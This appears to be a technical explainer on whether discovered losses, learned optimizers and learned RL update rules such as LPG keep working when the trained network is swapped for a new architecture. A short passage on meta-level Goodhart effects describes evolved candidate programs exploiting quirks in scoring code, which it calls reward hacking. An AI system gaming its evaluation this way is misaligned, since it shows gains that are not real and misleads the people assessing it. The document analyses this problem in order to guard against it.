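# Testing discovered losses and update rules on unseen inner-learner architectures

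## What is a discovered rule, and what does it mean to swap the inner learner?

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine which output it gives for which input. A rule sets the direction and size of each correction. Researchers have mostly written such rules by hand, as a loss function that scores the network's errors or as a formula that turns rewards into weight changes. A discovered rule instead comes from an automated search, which trains networks with candidate rules and keeps, or gradually improves, the candidates whose networks perform well.

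The trial networks are usually small and of few kinds. If a search finds a rule by training thousands of copies of one small network, the rule may work partly because it suits that network, and the search's scores would not reveal this. Testing for it requires swapping the inner learner, which means freezing the finished rule and using it to train a different network.

### The inner loop: a small network learns a grid game

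In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) built several toy games for their search. One is played on a board of five by seven squares that holds four objects. Two of the objects add a point when collected, and the other two subtract a point and end the game half the time. Collected objects reappear later on random squares, and a game lasts at most 500 moves. The player is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, which takes the positions of the objects as zeros and ones and outputs a probability for each move.

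The player's policy is the mapping from what it observes to those probabilities. The player's return, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ just below one. At γ = 0.995, a good object a hundred moves away counts for about 0.61 of a point. A value function gives the return the player can expect from each position under its present policy. Many hand-made methods also train the network to estimate this value, because a move that led to a higher return than estimated was probably good and should become more likely.

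After a stretch of play, a loss or update rule yields a gradient $g$, a list with one number per weight showing how the loss would change if that weight grew a little. An optimizer then uses $g$ to change the weights. Two optimizers are common. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate $\alpha$ and subtracts the result from the weights $\theta$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g$. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of recent gradients and $v$ of their squares, and subtracts $\alpha\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It also applies a correction in the first few steps. Doubling every gradient doubles SGD's step but hardly changes Adam's.

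This whole process is the inner loop, which takes the network from fresh random weights $\theta_0$ to trained weights $\theta_N$. In this game, it lasts 30 million moves. The inner learner is the network being trained, together with its architecture, size, initialisation and optimizer.

### The outer loop: a search changes the rule

The inner loop runs inside a slower outer loop, which searches for the rule. The outer loop samples a game and a fresh network, trains the network with the current rule, measures how well the network plays, and changes the rule in the direction that would have made it play better. It then discards the network and samples another, keeping only the rule.

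Searches differ in how they alter the rule. If the rule is itself a neural network with parameters η, the search can differentiate the player's performance back through the weight updates that produced it. This gives a meta-gradient, a direction of improvement for η. Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the updates by adding random noise to η, training a player with each noisy version, and moving η towards the versions whose players scored well. Other searches work on readable formulas, either mutating them at random or asking a language model to propose the next one. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods.

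Terminology varies between papers. Many use "meta-training" for the outer search and "meta-testing" for applying the frozen rule afterwards. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) describes a "teacher" that trains fresh agents. An older word for the network being trained is "optimizee".

### Three places where a discovered rule can sit

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, write one step of training as

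$$\theta_{\text{new}} = h_\psi\big(\theta,\ \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_\phi(y, f_\theta(x))\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $x$ is its input, $y$ is the information about the right answer, $\mathcal{L}_\phi$ is the loss and $h_\psi$ is the optimizer. A hand-designed loss might be squared error, and a hand-designed optimizer might be SGD.

A learned loss replaces $\mathcal{L}$. In the grid game, it would compute a single number from the observed positions, the chosen moves, their probabilities and the rewards, which an ordinary optimizer then minimizes. A search can also keep most of a hand-designed loss and replace one term.

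A learned optimizer replaces $h$ and leaves the loss unchanged. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) proposes one that is a tiny network of 197 parameters. It is applied separately to every weight in the inner learner, using 39 features of the weight and its gradient history to compute a change for that weight.

An update rule that produces targets takes in a stretch of play and returns what the network's outputs should have been at each moment. An ordinary gradient step then moves the outputs towards these targets. Hand-made methods do this too, for instance when they set the target for a value estimate to the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next position. A search can also determine what the network predicts. In Learned Policy Gradient, the rule for which Oh and colleagues built the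 grid game, and in its successor DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs extra numbers with no prescribed meaning, and the search determines what they come to predict.

| Kind of rule | What it replaces | What it reads | What it returns | What stays hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned loss | The loss, or a term in it | The network's outputs; correct answers or rewards | One number to minimise | The optimizer |
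| Update rule with targets | The formula for what the outputs should have been | Rewards, ends of games and the network's outputs over a stretch of play | A target for each output | The measure of distance to the target; the optimizer |
| Learned optimizer | SGD or Adam | Gradients and their running averages, often the weights, sometimes layer shapes | A change for each weight | The loss |

These categories overlap, because the distance between an output and its target is itself a loss. The DiscoRL project page describes its rule as a network that defines the loss function. Some rules fit no row of the table, such as the one in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018), which uses no loss in the inner loop. A small network attached to each neuron generates the error signal, and each connection's weight change is computed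 from the signals on either side of it.

A rule's interface is what it reads and what it returns, and it determines whether the inner learner can be swapped at all. A learned loss that reads only outputs and correct answers can attach to any network whose outputs have the right form. Bechtle and colleagues say such losses move easily between models because they don't depend on the network's weights. But the new network may still not learn anything useful from the loss, and the only way to find out is to train it.

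### What the outer search maximises

With the inner learner written in explicitly, the outer objective is

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau)}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p(a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim p(\theta_0 \mid a)}\big[\,G(\theta_N)\,\big].$$

The search looks for the η that maximizes this average. Here τ is a task, such as one version of the grid game; $a$ is a choice of architecture, size and optimizer; $\theta_0$ is a set of starting weights, drawn in a way that suits $a$; and $G(\theta_N)$ is the player's expected return after $N$ updates with the rule η. For an image classifier, validation accuracy would replace $G$.

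Published objectives tend to lack the middle average, the one over architectures. Oh and colleagues average over environments and initial parameters. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same two averages and adds the length of training to the task description. Neither formula has a term for the architecture, which is held constant.

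In practice, these searches used only a few inner learners. Oh and colleagues paired each of their fifteen training environments with one architecture and one optimizer. In nine environments the agent was a table with an entry for every state, updated by SGD, and in the other six it was a small network updated by Adam. The learner therefore varied only when the environment did, and the search never compared two networks in the same environment. Gaspard used a single network with two layers of 64 units for all sixteen generated games. Bechtle and colleagues used one small network for fitting sine curves and another for classifying digits.

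The main reason is compute, since every sample in the average is a training run and a search needs a great many of them. Even searches that vary the learner use ones that take little compute to train. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, wanted an optimizer for large modern networks, but training such networks inside the search would have taken too much compute. They instead sampled from about 6,000 smaller problems with varying datasets, batch sizes, architectures and initialisations, each taking at most a tenth of a second per training step. The 2018 search for an unsupervised rule sampled networks of two to five layers with 64 to 512 units in each.

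For a search like that, a "held-out" architecture can be inside or outside the range the search samples from. A three-layer network with 200 units may never have been sampled but still be well inside that range. A ten-layer network is outside it and is a much harder test. When $p(a)$ contains only one network, almost any change to the architecture puts it outside the range.

### What can change in a swap

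The grid game is convenient here because a five-by-seven board suits nearly every sort of network.

| Property | In the grid game | A possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 32 hidden units | 512 hidden units |
| Depth | One hidden layer | Four hidden layers |
| Network family | Dense, every unit connected to every input | Convolutional, the same small filter applied across the board |
| Activation function | ReLU, which sets negative signals to zero | tanh, which squashes signals between −1 and 1 |
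| Recurrence | None; each move depends on the current board | A memory that the network carries from move to move |
| Optimizer | Adam | SGD, or Adam with another learning rate |
| Batch size | 64 parallel games of 20 moves per update | Eight parallel games |
| Training length | 30 million moves | 300 million moves |

Batch size and training length are settings of the training run more than properties of the network, and authors classify them differently. Jackson and colleagues, for example, treat training length as part of the task. The table includes both settings because a discovered rule can depend on them as much as on depth or width. The word "task" can also mislead, because in the literature on learned optimizers it commonly includes the network. Metz and colleagues in 2022 define a task as an architecture with its initial weights, a source of data and a loss. A claim that an optimizer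 works on "new tasks" may therefore concern new networks, new data or both.

### Meta-overfitting and the meta-level Goodhart effect

A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. Meta-overfitting is the same failure one level up, with tasks and learners in place of examples. The outer search has a small sample when measured by the number of tasks and learners. Oh and colleagues simulated roughly ten billion steps of play, but they used only fifteen environments with one fixed learner each, and more steps would not have enlarged that sample. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, compare this to a researcher who keeps adjusting a method while watching the validation score. The score ends up overstating how well the method works, even though nobody trained on the validation data.

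The meta-level Goodhart effect concerns how the outer search raises its score. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), one of several recent works to apply the law to machine learning, counts the finite sample behind a measured objective as a source of error separate from any mismatch between the objective and the designer's goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, two of which fit an outer search closely. In the regressional kind, score and goal correlate imperfectly, so choosing the top scorer among many candidates partly selects for luck. In the extremal kind, strong optimisation reaches unusual candidates for which the correlation no longer holds, and weaker optimisation may have given no warning of this.

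If the player in the grid game uses SGD with a learning rate ten times too small, a candidate loss that is ten times too large compensates. Its score rises and the search keeps it, although it is no better as a way of learning from rewards. For a player with a well-chosen learning rate, the same loss makes the parameter updates ten times too large.

A rule can also become fitted to the training length used in the search. Training an inner learner to completion takes a lot of compute, so searches often score a rule on short stretches of training. As Metz and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper, the best rule for a short stretch need not be the best for the full run. When the search evolves programs, a candidate may exploit a quirk in the scoring code. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that one candidate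 with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its trick through the population. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines as a gain in measured performance without a corresponding gain in the intended objective.

Testing on a held-out learner can expose quirks that belong to the original learner, such as the wrong learning rate above. It cannot reveal a fault that the old and new set-ups share. If the scoring code has a bug, for example, a rule that exploits the bug will score very well on every network. A poor result on a held-out learner also doesn't prove exploitation, because the rule may simply have specialised in the only kind of network it trained.

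### One change at a time, or several

A one-factor swap changes one property of the inner learner and keeps the task, the data and, unless it is the property being tested, the training length fixed. In the grid game, this could mean using 512 hidden units instead of 32, with the same board and the same 30 million moves. Metz and colleagues tested their 2020 optimizer this way, varying the width of a network and then its batch size while keeping the rest of the problem fixed. In practice, such a swap can change slightly more than one factor. The wider layer in the grid game has sixteen times as many weights, usually starts with smaller ones, and may need a different learning rate.

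In a joint swap, the learner changes along with the task or environment. This is the common case in reinforcement learning, often because the old learner cannot handle the new environment. For example, a table with one entry per state cannot play an Atari game from the screen, so moving a rule from a grid world to Atari also requires replacing the table. Jackson and colleagues also test their frozen rules on unseen environments and unseen agent architectures together.

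When a rule is tested on a new game and a new network at once, success is evidence that it can handle both changes, at least in that combination, but failure could come from the game, the network or the pairing of the two. Separating these causes requires testing the new network on the old game and, if the old network can play the new game, the old network on the new game. It also requires a tuned hand-designed baseline on each network, because a wider network may play better under any rule. The quantity to measure is the transfer gap, which is the part of the rule's advantage over that baseline that disappears when the learner changes.

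## Why would a rule that trains one network well fail on another?

A discovered rule can fit a new network's interface and still train the network badly, because how well the rule works also depends on properties of the network that the interface doesn't specify. A search that always trains the same kind of network can produce a rule that depends on that kind of network's properties.

### What the interface leaves out

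The claim that DiscoRL is independent of the agent's architecture starts from an interface that contains the network's outputs but not its weights. A learned loss with such an interface supplies only part of each weight change. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{M} = J^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{M}}{\partial f},$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the learned loss, $f$ is the list of outputs, and $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each output moves when each weight moves. The loss determines $\partial \mathcal{M}/\partial f$, and the network determines $J$. After a small SGD step with learning rate η, the outputs change by roughly

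$$\Delta f \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{M}}{\partial f}.$$

If two networks have identical outputs, the loss has the same gradient with respect to those outputs in both. An update can still change the outputs by very different amounts because $JJ^\top$ differs between the networks. A loss that depends only on $f$ cannot correct for this difference.

A learned loss can also depend on the form of the network's outputs. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities that sum to one. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, found that many of their learned classification losses exploited this constraint. Some of them, like the standard cross-entropy loss, give a gradient only for the correct class. This is enough with a softmax, because raising the correct class's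 probability lowers the total for the others. Such a loss also accepts outputs from a network that gives a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, but that network could minimise the loss by predicting yes for every class.

Learned optimizers can be applied to an even wider range of architectures. They often apply the same computation to every parameter, as *VeLO* (2022) points out, so the number and arrangement of the weights hardly affect whether they can be used. But their inputs change with the architecture. A convolutional filter applied at every square of the grid game's board has a gradient that sums over 35 positions, whereas a weight in a dense layer is used only once per board.

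The 197-parameter optimizer by Metz and colleagues partly compensates for differences between networks by rescaling every feature, except 11 that encode the step number, so that its mean square across a weight matrix is one. This removes the overall scale of the gradients but keeps the pattern within the matrix. In a dense layer where all entries of a feature have about the same size, each becomes roughly 1 in size. A language model's embedding table has one row per word, and a batch of text produces gradients only for the words in it. If one entry in a hundred is non-zero, rescaling makes those entries about 10 in size. An optimizer found by a search that used only dense layers may never have received such inputs, in which case the search did not constrain its output for them.

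### A learned loss can absorb the learning rate

The smallest possible example has one weight $w$ with the best value $w^*$. The ordinary loss is $\tfrac12 a(w-w^*)^2$, where the curvature $a$ describes how steeply the loss rises on either side of $w^*$. For a network with a single output and squared error, $a$ is just $J^2$, so it belongs to the inner learner. Suppose the search can change only one thing, a constant $c$ in front of the loss:

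$$\mathcal{M}_c(w) = c\cdot \tfrac12 a (w-w^*)^2.$$

The gradient is $ca(w-w^*)$. One SGD step gives $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta c a (w_t - w^*)$, and subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^* = (1-\eta c a)\,(w_t-w^*).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the error by $1-\eta c a$. With $\eta$ = 0.1 and $a$ = 1, the ordinary loss ($c$ = 1) leaves 90% of the error after each step. The search raises $c$ to 10, which makes the factor zero and solves the task in one step. The search has only corrected the step size, as with the grid-game player whose learning rate was too small.

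If the frozen loss trains a learner with $a$ = 3, the factor is 1 − 0.1·10·3 = −2. Each step moves the weight past its target to twice the distance on the other side. After ten steps the error is 1,024 times its original size.

| Inner learner | Error factor per step, $c$ = 1 | Error factor per step, $c$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, $a$ = 1 (used in the search) | 0.9 | 0 |
| η = 0.1, $a$ = 3 | 0.7 | −2 |
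| η = 1, $a$ = 1 | 0 | −9 |

The last row changes only the learning rate, to the value that suits the ordinary loss, and the discovered loss diverges even faster. Training is stable only if $\eta c a < 2$, so raising $c$ from 1 to 10 lowered the largest tolerable curvature from 20 to 2. Nothing in the search penalized this, since it trained only learners with a curvature of 1. If it had also included $a$ = 3, the best compromise for long runs would have been $c$ = 5, which halves the size of the error at every step for both learners.

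Real networks tolerate higher learning rates than this example does because their curvature changes during training. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, review earlier theory for two-layer linear networks with squared error. If the learning rate is between 2/$a$ and 4/$a$, where $a$ is the initial curvature, the loss rises at first, but the curvature falls until training becomes stable. For $a$ = 3, this range is 0.67 to 1.33. The example's effective learning rate, $\eta c$ = 1, is within this range, so a two-layer linear network might recover even though the single weight does not.

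Changing the optimizer has another effect. Multiplying the loss by $c$ multiplies every gradient by $c$. Adam's running average of gradients becomes $cm$, its running average of squares becomes $c^2v$, and its step becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{cm}{\sqrt{c^2v}+\epsilon} = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/c}.$$

Since ε is tiny, $c$ almost cancels. A loss selected under SGD because it had $c$ = 10 does no harm under Adam, but it loses its advantage. Switching from Adam to SGD is more dangerous. The score in an Adam search hardly depends on $c$, so the search may arbitrarily settle on $c$ = 1,000. SGD with η = 0.1 and $a$ = 1 would then multiply the error by −99 at every step. The cancellation also fails when the learned loss is one term in a sum, because $c$ then sets that term's weight relative to the others.

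### Learning rates and regularisers inside real learned losses

Raymond and colleagues looked for this effect in losses from their method EvoMAL, which evolves loss formulas and tunes their constants by gradient descent. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran the search separately at several learning rates. When the learning rate was too low, the learned losses beat cross-entropy by an artificially large margin. When it was too high, the margin was similar, but some runs failed to converge. Near the best learning rate, the learned losses still consistently beat cross-entropy.

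So the losses do implicitly tune the learning rate, but this doesn't explain their whole advantage. The experiment doesn't show how a loss found at one learning rate performs at another, because each rate had its own search. It does cast doubt on earlier papers, which reported accuracy gains of up to 5% over cross-entropy. Raymond and colleagues could not obtain such gains after tuning the baseline's learning rate and number of training steps, and they attribute part of the earlier gains to implicit tuning.

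The formulas themselves show where the learning rate sits. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, simplified two of the evolved losses to a common form. For a network that gives the correct class probability $p$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \phi_0\,\big|\log(\phi_1 p)\big|.$$

The factor φ₀ is the constant $c$ from the example above and acts exactly like SGD's learning rate. When φ₁ = 1, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy, which the search had rediscovered from data.

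With φ₁ slightly above 1, the loss reaches its minimum at $p = 1/\phi_1$ and rises beyond it, so it pushes the network away from complete certainty. Raymond connects this to label smoothing, a standard regulariser that replaces the target probability of 1 with $1-\xi+\xi/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes and ξ is a small constant. With φ₁ = 1.1, the learned loss is lowest at $p$ = 0.909, close to the target of 0.91 that label smoothing uses with ξ = 0.1 and ten classes. Raymond compared these two settings on CIFAR-10 and found that both made the network separate the classes more clearly in its last hidden layer. The two losses match closely only at the start and end of training, and the kink at $1/\phi_1$ can make the learned loss unstable.

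A regulariser inside a loss transfers differently from a learning rate. The best value of φ₁ depends on how overconfident the networks used in the search became on their data. The regulariser will hardly affect a smaller network that rarely assigns a probability above 0.9, while a larger network that memorises its training set may need a stronger correction. In both cases the new learner still trains, but it may lose the benefit for which the search selected the loss.

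### The same step has a larger effect in a wider layer

A learned optimizer directly controls the size of each weight change, so it can fail in a way that depends on width. The input to one unit in a layer is a weighted sum of $n$ signals, $h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$. If every weight changes by $\Delta w_i$, the sum changes by $\Delta h = \sum_i \Delta w_i x_i$. Let every signal be +1 or −1, and let every weight change by 0.001 in the direction that matches the sign of its signal. Every term then contributes +0.001, and

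$$\Delta h = 0.001\, n.$$

One step shifts the unit's input $h$ by 0.128 at width 128 and by 8.192 at width 8,192. Common initialisations scale the starting weights so that $h$ is of order 1 at every width. The step therefore changes $h$ slightly in the narrow layer, but in the wide layer the change is much larger than the initial value.

Both assumptions in this calculation are realistic. The optimizer by Metz and colleagues changes each weight by $0.001\,d\,e^{0.001m}$, where $d$ and $m$ are the two outputs of its small network. With $d$ near 1 and moderate $m$, the change is close to 0.001. The optimizer also rescales its inputs, so smaller gradients in a wider layer don't automatically produce smaller steps.

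The signs match because, for a single training example, the gradient for $w_i$ is $x_i$ times a number that all the unit's weights share. A step that follows the sign of the gradient is therefore perfectly aligned with the input. Averaging over a batch weakens this alignment. If the signs were unrelated, the terms would mostly cancel and the shift would grow only with $\sqrt{n}$, from 0.011 at width 128 to 0.091 at width 8,192.

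Haas and colleagues measured alignment in Transformers of different widths over about 2,000 batches. Alignment weakened during training but hardly depended on width, which supports growth in proportion to $n$. Consistent with this, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) found in *μLO* that when learned optimizers trained wide networks with standard scaling, unit inputs blew up after some training steps. The inputs remained stable across widths under maximal update parametrization, which scales initial weights and updates according to width.

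Growth of this kind doesn't always stop a network from learning. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so it stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become. Under squared error, the gradient grows with the output, and training collapses. Haas and colleagues call the milder case controlled divergence. They use it to explain why the best learning rates for standard networks of width $n$ often fall roughly with $1/\sqrt{n}$, although older theory predicted instability for learning rates that shrink more slowly than $1/n$. Between widths 128 and 8,192, this means the best learning rate falls by a factor of about 8 instead of 64, while a rule with a fixed step size doesn't reduce it at all.

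### Corrections for errors that the new network doesn't make

A search can also improve its score by correcting mistakes that its own small learners tend to make. Suppose that the player in the grid game systematically underestimates values because its network is too small, and that its estimates reach only 80% of their targets. An update rule could compensate by multiplying the value of the next position by 1.25 before using it:

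$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\cdot 1.25\, V(\text{next}).$$

The two errors cancel for the small network, so its targets are correct. A larger network that fits its targets accurately would do worse with this rule because it doesn't need the correction. With γ = 0.995, each update feeds its estimates back at 1.25·0.995 ≈ 1.24 times their size, so they grow without limit.

This example is hypothetical, and evidence that isolates the mechanism is scarce. The best indication comes from Metz and colleagues, who searched for a learned optimizer using a small dense network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and regularly tested it on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. At first the optimizer improved on both tasks and beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on each. Later it kept improving on the dense network but got worse on the convolutional one. The late improvements must have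 come from something specific to the search's task. But the network and the images changed together, so we can't attribute the damage to the network alone.

Hand-designed optimizers have the same weakness. When Metz and colleagues tuned NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on the Fashion-MNIST task, searching longer eventually hurt performance on two of four other tasks. Tuning on a single learner can therefore cause overfitting even when the optimizer has only eight adjustable settings.

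Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) give a milder example in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. They searched for optimizers using a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, trained on images of eight by eight pixels, then used those optimizers to train large image models. The learned optimizers tended to overfit with the data augmentation (random distortions of the training images) that suited AdamW, another variant of Adam, and needed stronger augmentation to do well. Perhaps a 32-unit network has too little capacity to memorise much, so the search rarely penalised optimizers that encourage memorisation. Huang, Thérien and colleagues don't test this explanation.

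### Training for longer than the search did

Larger networks usually train for longer, so changing a network's size often changes the training length too. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained their two smaller language models on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the model with 124 million parameters received about four times as much text as the one with 30 million.

Small errors have more time to accumulate in a longer run. Huang and colleagues write the distance between the actual weights at step $m$ and the ideal ones as

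$$\theta_m-\theta_m^* \approx \sum_{n=0}^{m-1} C_{n,m}\,\epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the update at step $n$ and $C_{n,m}$ describes how that error has grown or shrunk by step $m$. If errors shrink by 10% per step, old ones soon stop mattering. If they grow by 0.1% per step, an early error is about seven times larger after 2,000 steps, which a search might tolerate. After 20,000 steps it is almost 500 million times larger.

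Searches also include little late training. They usually start every run from fresh random weights, so every run covers the early steps but few continue into the late ones. A common method draws the length $N$ of each run with probability proportional to $1/N$. With lengths between 100 and 10,000 steps, half of the runs end before step 1,000 and only 15% reach step 5,000. To counteract this, Huang and colleagues let many runs resume from a saved late state. This destabilised the search when used alone, so they combined it with early imitation of a hand-designed optimizer. On a small language model, the resulting optimizer's lead over a version that used only imitation grew later in training.

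An optimizer that takes the step number as input will also receive unfamiliar values when a run lasts longer than those used in the search. One time feature in the optimizer by Metz and colleagues is $\tanh(t/10{,}000)$, where $t$ is the current step. This feature never rose above 0.20 in their searches, which used runs of 2,000 steps, but it reaches 0.96 at step 20,000.

Learned losses can favour short runs too. Raymond and colleagues scored each candidate after only 500 training steps. Their preliminary tests had shown that this introduced little bias, yet some losses that scored far better than their competitors during the search were only marginally better after full training. The researchers suspect that these losses had raised the effective learning rate, which speeds up early progress but doesn't necessarily produce a better final network.

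Learned optimizers do not always fail on long runs. *VeLO*'s optimizer generalises poorly to runs longer than those in its search, according to Thérien and colleagues, but *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports one whose search used only 160 steps per run and which still trained language models successfully for 100,000 steps. In one set-up, that optimizer updated every part of the network except the embedding and output layers, so the result may not extend to them.

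### What generalisation bounds cover

Theory can guarantee the performance of a learned optimizer on problems it has not met, but only under conditions that a swap usually breaks. Take a frozen rule and score its failures between 0 and 1 on $N$ new problems, drawn independently from a distribution $P$. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{average failure on } P \;\le\; \text{average failure on the sample} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

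With 1,000 problems and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04. If the same problems were also used to find the rule, the bound needs an extra penalty. In PAC-Bayes theory, this penalty grows with how far the search moved the rule from a starting guess fixed in advance. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, train optimizers by directly minimising a bound of this type, and the performance they guarantee for learned optimizers is better than what the non-learned versions achieve in practice. They describe many earlier bounds as loose or hard to compute.

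The guarantees hold for a fixed number of optimization steps and for problems from the same distribution as the sample. These problems differ only in a parameter, such as the image to restore or the position of a quadcopter, and all have the same number of variables. A wider network has more weights, so it falls outside this set of problems.

After a swap, the strength of the simple bound above depends on how often the search draws the new learner. If the search draws a learner with probability $q$, that learner's average failure can be at most $1/q$ times the overall average. With an overall failure of 0.05 and $q$ = 0.1, the limit is 0.5, which is weak but still informative. For a held-out learner, $q$ is zero, so the bound allows complete failure no matter how many problems the sample contained.

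Some theoretical work avoids assuming a shared distribution by adding other requirements. *M-L2O* (2023) distinguishes between the problems used for the search, for a short adaptation phase and for the final test. It searches for an optimizer that performs well after one further update to its own parameters, so the rule must be adapted before it is applied to a new network. A guarantee for the adapted optimizer would not cover the optimizer used without adaptation. Safeguarding, which Sambharya and Stellato also review, replaces any learned update that fails a convergence test with a safe hand-designed one. This can guarantee eventual convergence on a new problem if the hand-designed method already has that guarantee there, but it does not guarantee that the learned optimizer will still be faster.

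## Do learned policy-gradient rules work with new agent networks?

Many discovered rules for reinforcement learning build on policy gradients, which make an action more likely if it turned out well and less likely if it turned out badly. Such rules have trained Atari agents with larger networks than any used in discovering the rules. Nearly every test also changed the game, so it is hard to tell how much the change of network alone reduced performance.

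### How Learned Policy Gradient updates an agent

In A2C (advantage actor-critic), a common hand-designed method, a move counts as good if it led to a higher return than the agent's value estimate predicted. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) replaces both the estimate and the comparison. For each position $s$, the agent's network outputs a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each move $a$, and a prediction vector $y_\theta(s)$ of 30 numbers that sum to one. The search determines what these numbers mean.

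Each update starts with 20 steps of play. For each step, LPG takes as input the prediction vectors for the current and following positions, the probability that the policy gave to the chosen move, the reward, the discount factor and a marker for the end of a game. A small network first compresses each prediction vector to a single number. The inputs don't include the board or the available moves, so Oh and colleagues could apply the rule to games with any kind of observation and any number of moves.

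These inputs go into an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory carries information along a sequence. It has 256 units and runs backward from the last of the 20 steps to the first, so its output for a move can depend on what happened afterwards. The memory resets wherever a game ended. In early experiments, this improved generalisation because it made patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

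For each step the LSTM produces two targets. The first, $\hat\pi$, is a single number that determines how much more or less likely the chosen move should become. The second, $\hat y$, is a new distribution over the 30 predictions. The agent's weights then change in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big].$$

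The first term is an ordinary policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of A2C's comparison. If the player moved left with probability 0.2 and $\hat\pi$ = 2, the gradient for the logit of "left" is 2·(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. A negative $\hat\pi$ would lower that logit. The second term moves the predictions towards $\hat y$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal, and $\alpha_y$ weights this term.

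Changing the predictions has no direct effect on the policy, but later updates take the predictions as input. Games in the search lasted up to 2,000 steps, and a reward beyond the current 20 steps can influence an update only through the predictions. A rule that turned them into something like a value estimate would therefore have had an advantage in the search. To check whether LPG does this, Oh and colleagues froze a policy in a grid world, let LPG update only the predictions, and trained a small network to recover the true values from them. It did so almost as accurately as a hand-designed estimate at the same discount factor, and more accurately at lower ones. The agents in this analysis were tabular, so we can't conclude from it that the predictions acquire the same meaning in a convolutional network playing Atari.

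### From tables and small networks to Atari

The table lists the agents in the search's fifteen environments and the one in the Atari test.

| Setting | Agent | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Search, nine environments | Table with an entry for every state | SGD |
| Search, three environments | One dense layer of 16 or 32 units | Adam |
| Search, two environments | One convolutional layer of 16 filters, then 32 dense units | Adam |
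| Search, one environment | Convolutional layers of 32, 16 and 16 filters, then 256 dense units | Adam |
| Test on Atari | Convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 64 filters, then 512 dense units | Adam |

The learning rates in the search also varied widely. The tables in one group of environments used SGD with rates of 20, 40 or 80, while the small networks used Adam with rates between 0.0005 and 0.01. Oh and colleagues noticed that badly matched rates would give a shared rule contradictory signals, since the best size of $\hat\pi$ would be small in one environment and large in another. They used a bandit, an algorithm that tries options and increasingly favours the successful ones, to choose the learning rate and $\alpha_y$ for each environment. With fixed settings, the search tended to become unstable.

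This should make the rule less likely to learn to compensate for one badly chosen learning rate. A new agent still needs tuning, however, because the bandit needs many complete training runs and is used only during the search. For Atari, Oh and colleagues tried three learning rates and three values of $\alpha_y$ by hand.

LPG then trained agents on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, with three runs per game. The agents finished above human level on 14 games. LPG had beaten A2C on most of the search environments, but it trailed A2C overall on Atari, where the games, the networks and several training settings all changed together. It still beat A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham.

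The results on the 14 games show that a rule found with tables and small networks can train a considerably larger network. This was far from guaranteed, because an update can go wrong in many ways in an unfamiliar network. Comparing the agent with human players doesn't measure the transfer gap, however. The comparison with A2C is more relevant, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new network from that of the much harder games.

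The Atari network was also closer to the search networks than a contrast between tables and Atari suggests. One search environment already used three convolutional layers followed by a dense layer, so the Atari test used a larger network of the same type. Testing a recurrent network, or one that played from the screen without convolutions, would have shown whether the rule works with a different type.

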